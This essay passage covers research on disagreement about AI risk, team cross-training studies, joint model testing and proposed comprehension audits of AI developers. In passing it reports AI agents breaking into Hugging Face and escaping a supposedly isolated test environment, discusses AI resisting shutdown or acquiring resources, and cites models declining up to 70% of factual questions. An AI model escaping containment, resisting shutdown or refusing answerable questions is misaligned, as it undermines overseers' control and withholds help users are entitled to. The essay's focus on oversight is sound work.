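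Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, and the other two were specialists in subjects related to the risks. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants also debated on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative.

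The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below a million or the world economy stays tiny for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Median risk estimate, start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk estimate, end | 0.12% | 20% |
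| Mean risk estimate, start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean risk estimate, end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 (median) | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future (median) | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years (median) | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not move clearly in either direction. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded after the release of GPT-4 made AI a political issue. Only one cited something closer to an argument, namely a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

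A failure to understand each other does not explain the result well, because when participants listed the best arguments on each side at the end, the two groups' lists largely matched. Rosenberg and colleagues accept, however, that summarising an argument may require less understanding than being moved by it. The result also counts against Field's suggestion that scepticism about AI safety comes mostly from unfamiliarity with the research, since these sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and remained sceptical. But the institute had chosen them partly because they had already given low estimates with good reasons, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people.

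### What the disagreement was about

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

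Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by their probability. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1% to the average. Sceptics with very low estimates cannot consistently expect any single question to change their minds much, although a surprising answer still could.

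The two groups mostly disagreed about the speed and form of the danger. Both expected powerful AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over 1,000 years were fairly close. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be difficult. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. These differences are more basic than whether someone regards AI as a tool or an agent, because they concern what counts as good evidence about the future.

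*Why They Disagree*, a later analysis of debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly traced disagreement about existential risk more to beliefs about causes than to moral values. People who all want to avoid catastrophe can therefore still disagree strongly, and appealing to that shared aim is unlikely to bring them closer to agreement.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. There have been some since 2023, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts would show whether the break-in changed their minds. Progress has also been faster than either side of the institute's earlier tournament expected. In 2022, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030, but AI models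 reached gold-medal level in 2025.

But people can fit the same event into different frames. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that if an AI resisted being switched off, a worried participant might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine an incident that met the definition only on a technicality. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether people they respected would change their minds. They may defer to their peers, or they may take the change as a sign of important new evidence. In either case, winning over one trusted engineer may do more to change a lab's frame than sending the same argument to everyone at the lab.

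### Reframing and persuasion

Of the three influences, discussion has the best record of helping people find out where they disagree, but it has a poor record of changing firm beliefs. It seems to work better when people can try the technology and have it changed, as VoiceTech's representatives did. Events can shift people's attention almost at once, but they are more likely to change beliefs if people have agreed beforehand what the event would mean. Authority can change behaviour quickly, but it is often hard to tell whether beliefs have changed too.

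Authority and money also affect who gets to persuade others. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funded the forecasting exchange. Its staff recommended some of the worried participants and some of the material on AI risk that the institute asked the sceptics to read. The sceptics could also attend three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk, one of whom was from the foundation. The institute arranged nothing comparable to present the sceptical case to the worried group. This imbalance cannot explain why the groups failed to converge, because the sceptics' estimates hardly moved.

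A regulator's staff would be in a weaker position than those sceptics, who were free to disagree and did not depend on the worried group for information. Suppose a developer runs a two-day workshop on AI agents for officials who have only used chatbots. The officials learn how agents use tools and why they fail, which they need to know. But they see only the developer's demonstrations and hear which risks its engineers consider realistic. They may leave with a more accurate understanding of agents but also with the industry's view of which questions are worth asking, and may find it hard to separate the two.

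It is reasonable to check whether the stronger party also changed anything. VoiceTech's employees changed the software after listening to representatives, whereas the dominant group in Lin and Cornford's case was seeking support for a choice it had already made. If officials revise their rules after every workshop and the developer never revises anything, the developer is probably persuading them more than learning from them. The developer could still be right, so the officials also need a way to test what they heard, such as evaluators whom the developer does not pay and a session with its critics.

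Looking for cruxes is another safeguard. Before the workshop, the developer and the officials could each write down what they expect and what would change their minds. The developer might predict that no outside tester will get an agent out of its test environment within six months, and agree to stop relying on that environment if one succeeds. The officials might agree to drop a proposed restriction if several independent teams try and fail. The test results would then matter more than how many engineers the developer could send to explain its view.

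## Joint training, shared exercises and tests of understanding

In joint training, developers and officials are both expected to learn, whereas in a workshop that a developer runs for officials, only the officials are. The two groups might adopt a standard that neither had before, practise each other's jobs or rehearse an emergency together. Psychologists have tested several of these methods in experiments, mostly with military simulations.

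### A common scale for uncertain information

Two teams working on the same problem may define it differently, which researchers call a representational gap. Frame-of-reference training tries to close the gap by giving people from different groups common categories and standards for judging a situation. In *Same Page, Different Books*, Firth, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) tested this training on 249 multiteam systems, which are sets of specialised teams that depend on one another to reach a common goal.

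US Air Force officers worked in systems of 14 people on a simulation used in leadership courses. Performance depended heavily on knowing where targets were, and some position reports were more certain than others. Only the leadership team in each system received the three-minute training, which consisted of a handout and a short explanation of criteria for rating confidence in a target's location. Without such criteria, one team might call a location certain after a single sighting while another waited for two, and a leader who heard "certain" from both could not tell the difference.

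The training improved the systems' performance by helping their teams coordinate with one another. It helped more when members also coordinated well within each team, although this depended on what the team did. The effects on coordination were mostly small, but the training also cost little. Firth and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller representational gaps. That explanation comes from their theory, and the training could also have worked by reminding leaders to ask how certain a report was.

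AI evaluators could use a similar scale. They might agree with officials before testing that a model can do a task "reliably" only if it succeeds in nine attempts out of ten. Each evaluator could still decide independently what to test. But the officers shared an employer and a goal, so none of them gained by overstating their confidence. A developer who wants to release a model may have reason to argue for a looser definition.

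Training only the leaders also worked in an earlier experiment. In *Leadership in Multiteam Systems*, DeChurch and Marks (2006) had 384 undergraduates fly simulated F-22 missions in 64 systems of three teams each. Some leaders learned an effective strategy and practised planning with it, while others watched a video of good coordination. Both kinds of training improved how leaders led and how well the teams worked together. The equivalent leaders in AI oversight may be the few managers and officials who receive everyone's findings.

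### Learning one another's jobs

In cross-training, team members learn one another's roles. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998), in *The impact of cross-training and work-load on team functioning*, studied 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task. Members of cross-trained teams knew more about one another's roles, and rotating people through the positions worked well for tasks in which members depended heavily on one another.

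*The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues, 2002) reports two experiments, with 45 and 49 teams. In both, cross-training gave members more similar mental models of how the team should interact. Teams with more similar models coordinated better, and this accounted for the link between shared models and performance. But the results were inconsistent on how deep the training had to be. The depth matters because hearing an evaluator describe the job might take an engineer an hour, while learning to do it could take weeks.

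Other results are less encouraging. *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training* found only weak support for full cross-training in an experiment with simulated helicopter missions. In *Cross-training in virtual teams*, Pryor found that cross-training affected members' knowledge of who knows what but had no effect on performance. Pryor suggests that the training may have been too weak or overloaded people with information. The groups that oversee AI are also dispersed, so this result may be more relevant to them than results from teams in one room.

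In *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams*, Salas, Nichols and Driskell (2007) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that team training in general had a small-to-moderate benefit. They concluded that the best training would teach members to change how they coordinate and to manage with less communication.

Perturbation training disrupts a team while it is still learning. *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems* gives the example of unexpectedly cutting a communication link, which forces the team to find another way to work together. *Training adaptive teams* (2010) compared this method with cross-training and with ordinary training in procedures. Twenty-six teams flew nine simulated drone missions, three of which tested how they coped with new situations. Teams with perturbation training did significantly better than the others on two of these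 three tests. Cross-trained teams had the highest average on the third and gained more shared knowledge about teamwork. Teams that had learned only procedures adapted worst.

An AI company could borrow the idea by rehearsing an incident while its monitoring is down and the usual expert is unreachable. If OpenAI's security responders and safety researchers had rehearsed their response to an escape together before June 2026, they might have discovered that the two groups classified contact between agents differently.

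### Training in hospitals

Physicians and pharmacists differ in training and vocabulary, as engineers and officials do. *Effects of Cross-Training on Medical Teams’ Teamwork and Collaboration* (Hedges, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that paired 12 physicians with 12 pharmacists, all trainees at the same hospital. In half the pairs, the physician practised calculating a drug dose and the pharmacist practised putting a breathing tube into a simulated patient. In the other pairs, each person practised their own job. The study took each participant less than an hour.

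Afterwards, people rated their own teamwork. The average rose from 79% to 85% of the maximum among those who had swapped roles, and from 82% to 85% among the rest. Hedges and colleagues report that only the first increase was statistically significant, but they did not test whether one group had gained more than the other. Since both ended at about 85%, the study is weak evidence for swapping roles. The researchers' more interesting observation was that the pharmacists needed the physicians' help to place the tube during the training, so the physicians had to explain a job they normally just did.

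*Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements* (Beaugé, Kusch and colleagues, 2026) measured mental models directly. In the study, 29 trauma teams from six hospitals, with 186 members, received six hours of training with simulated patients. Before and after the training, members answered questions such as who was responsible for a given task, and the researchers calculated how often the members' answers agreed.

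| Average agreement within teams | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for tasks, training with checklists | 61% | 74% |
| Responsibility for tasks, training without checklists | 62% | 71% |
| Communication, training with checklists | 81% | 83% |
| Communication, training without checklists | 80% | 82% |

Agreement rose clearly in both groups, and the checklists made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that practising together may matter more than the document a team uses, although a larger study might find that checklists improve agreement about tasks. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. The score measured only agreement, so two nurses who named the same wrong doctor would have raised it. The researchers did not measure whether the teams treated patients better.

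### Generalists, personal ties and staff exchanges

An organisation can also hire or develop people who have worked in several roles. *Managing Coordination in Multiteam Systems* (de Vries, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2016) studied 3,304 people on a US Air Force course, grouped into 236 multiteam systems of 14 people each. Broad experience could help teams coordinate, but it could also draw them away from difficult specialist work. Which effect prevailed depended on how closely a central team worked with the specialised ones. A regulator that moves staff between legal work and model testing could similarly end up with people who can talk to colleagues in both areas but avoid the hardest technical questions.

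Wudaru and Prencipe (2026), in *Bridging representational gaps through identification*, ask why people would make the effort to understand another group. They argue that closing a gap between groups requires understanding the other person's view and having enough trust, respect and liking for them to take it seriously. People who identify strongly with their own professional group tend to defend its view, which widens the gap, while those who identify with particular colleagues are more willing to listen and may encourage others to do the same. Wudaru and Prencipe also point out that people often mistake a difference in how they define a problem for a flaw in the other person's character or motives.

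The paper presents these as propositions and includes no experiment to test them. They also concern teams within an organisation. Personal ties between a regulator and a company have a drawback, because an inspector who likes an engineer may find it harder to fail the engineer's work.

Staff exchanges build such ties deliberately. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has an Experiential Learning Program that sends its medical-device reviewers to see how manufacturers and hospitals develop and use the products. The visits are not inspections, so companies can explain their work without the reviewers looking for violations. Reviewers plausibly come back better informed, but that alone would not show that they catch more faults. A fair test would give the same applications to reviewers who had gone on visits and reviewers who had not. The applications would contain known faults,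 including some that manufacturers tend to overlook. If the reviewers who had gone on visits found more of the ordinary faults but fewer of the overlooked ones, they would have learned to miss what manufacturers miss, as well as gaining some of their knowledge.

### Rehearsing a train crash

Emergency services provide evidence from a more realistic setting, because agencies that rarely work together have to act quickly on one another's information. Waring, Alison and colleagues (2018), in *Information sharing in interteam responses to disaster*, observed a nine-hour British exercise with 1,000 responders. The exercise simulated a train derailing and hitting a building and several vehicles, with 175 actors and members of the public playing casualties. Senior commanders met to set overall aims, while tactical commanders met separately to coordinate the response.

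Differences in vocabulary caused delays. At one meeting, the transport police mentioned a "casualty clearing station" and the local police asked about "casualty reception". The local council had already set up a centre for survivors but mentioned it only ten minutes later, apparently because nobody had used the council's term for it. Going over the same subject repeatedly made meetings overrun, so the senior and tactical groups often met at the same time and could not update each other. The senior commanders knew about a possible gas leak early on, but nobody invited the gas company to the first tactical meeting. The tactical commanders did not learn how serious the explosion risk was until their third meeting, after responders had entered areas that might have been dangerous.

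Explaining why they needed something helped people get it. It could also help when the information was unavailable. The fire service wanted to know how many people had been at the scene so that it would know when to stop searching. Once the police understood this, they replied that they could not give a reliable number. The fire service could then stop waiting for one, and it planned to take the wreckage apart piece by piece, which would take days or weeks. An evaluator who explains why a test needs a particular log might likewise learn that the developer never kept one.

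Sharing everything did not help, as some agencies recited all they knew and others stopped listening. Communication improved when the main emergency services talked in a smaller group first, which they did before three of the four senior meetings. In the meeting without this earlier talk, unclear or overlong messages took up about four times as much of the discussion as in any of the others. But a simulated helicopter crash had just added a second emergency, which could also explain the confusion.

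The observers' rating of communication among the tactical commanders fell from 68% to 44%, then rose to 100% in the last three hours, after the main services had decided to stay in one place between meetings. By then they also knew much more about the accident, so the rise was probably not all due to staying together.

The evidence that earlier joint training helps is weaker still. Commanders said in interviews that having trained or worked together before had helped them, but the researchers interviewed only seven and did not compare agencies that had trained together with agencies that had not. The gas company's absence at least fits what the commanders said, since utility companies take part in fewer joint exercises than the emergency services do.

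*Examining Multiteam Systems Across Context and Type* (Campbell, Torres and colleagues, 2022) analysed 40 failures in emergency response, transport, business and the military. Teams did more to coordinate their own members than to coordinate with other teams, and the problem was worse when the teams came from different organisations. The paper recommends training all the teams together, which is sensible but which the study did not test. It also included no successes, which might have shown the same pattern.

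If an AI company rehearses an agent's escape only with its own staff, it leaves out the organisations whose servers the agent might reach. A joint exercise before the July 2026 break-in could have established whom OpenAI and Hugging Face should each call, even if they had never agreed on what counts as an escape.

### When developers and institutes test models together

Joint work on AI has mostly been testing. Government institutes in an international network have run joint exercises since November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. In a later exercise, institutes ran the same safety tests in ten languages and found that AI and human graders sometimes disagreed. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents and examined how settings such as temperature and the number of attempts affected the results.

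These exercises help evaluators discover differences in method that might not show in their separate reports. Each exercise addressed a harder problem than the last, so the institutes' practice has developed. But the participants all do much the same job, and the exercises did not test how officials understand the results. Evaluators could agree on every setting and still produce a score that a regulator misreads.

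In an unusual exchange between competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025, with some of the safeguards around them relaxed. Both published their findings in August. Anthropic cautioned that the comparison was not exact, partly because each company knew its own models better.

One result exposed a difference in assumptions as well as method. In tests of factual accuracy, OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Which models did better depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer. The refusals might suit someone building a medical assistant, but not someone who wants help with a pub quiz. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the right balance was probably somewhere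 in between.

It is hard to tell how much the exchange changed either company's practice. Anthropic wrote that it had learned about its models' limitations and improved its testing tools. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it had released that model before the findings came out and might have made the same improvements anyway.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Joint testing shows what a model does. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test whether the people who built the model understand their own work. Independent auditors would question the staff responsible for a piece of research, and the company would have to stop relying on that research if nobody could explain it.

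The auditors first choose a contribution, which is a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a change to model training or a finished experiment. A contribution may include hundreds of runs by AI agents, but the people who directed the work and accepted the results are responsible for all of it. Auditors can choose one at random, because it is important, or because people seem to have reviewed it very little.

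Because the auditors choose contributions at random, they can calculate how many audits they need. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance requires 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. The method could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding with a modest number of audits, but it would easily miss an isolated case.

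The auditors prepare by reading the code, the experiment's design and the records of decisions. They tell the team about this only when they schedule the meeting, which they hold soon afterwards so that nobody has time to cram. The company decides who attends, but the auditors can require others who worked on the contribution to come.

The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last up to ninety minutes. The staff explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

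The depth of understanding they must show depends on the subject.

| Depth | Subjects | What the staff must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the team did the work | Someone present can answer each question thoroughly |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Someone present knows them well and has examined them with care |
| Limited understanding | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry generally knows |

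No single person has to know everything, which is realistic for work that many people share. The lowest standard is also realistic, since nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, but a team could pass without knowing why its model deceives people.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important parts and comes with a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap results in a failure. The team must then stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the staff have closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. A team that fails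 to meet the auditors in time faces the same restrictions. The company may not punish individuals for a failure.

The prospect of an audit might change behaviour even if few audits took place. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. They acknowledge that auditors might hesitate to fail a company they depend on, and that competition could push companies to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by outsiders the company does not choose, and would rotate auditors between teams.

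### What a comprehension audit could miss

A team can understand its work and still be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues describe a fictional team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline and passes the test because it understands exactly what it postponed. Errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures either. In June 2026, the people who built OpenAI's test environment could probably have explained its design well while wrongly believing that it was isolated. An auditor would have exposed the mistake only if they had thought to ask about the service that supported the environment.

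The audits also do not test whether different groups agree. A developer's staff could pass while the regulator had a very different idea of what the model was. Auditors would repeat the staff's answers in their own words to check that they had understood them, which could reveal differences between auditor and engineer. A regulator could also put a few of the same questions to the officials who rely on the report. If an engineer said that a safeguard was separate from the model and an official said that it was part of the model, they could resolve this before the official approved anything.

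So far no company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot in which two full-time auditors would carry out about 22 audits. They estimate the pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors to the company's systems. The two auditors would grade each team independently before comparing notes, and one criterion for the pilot's success would be that they agree at least 90% of the time.

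The pilot would not require the company to halt anything, so it could not show whether managers would stop a valuable release because three engineers had given poor answers. If nearly every team passed, either the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. Auditors could tell which by also examining a few engineers on projects they had never worked on. If those engineers passed too, the questions were too easy.
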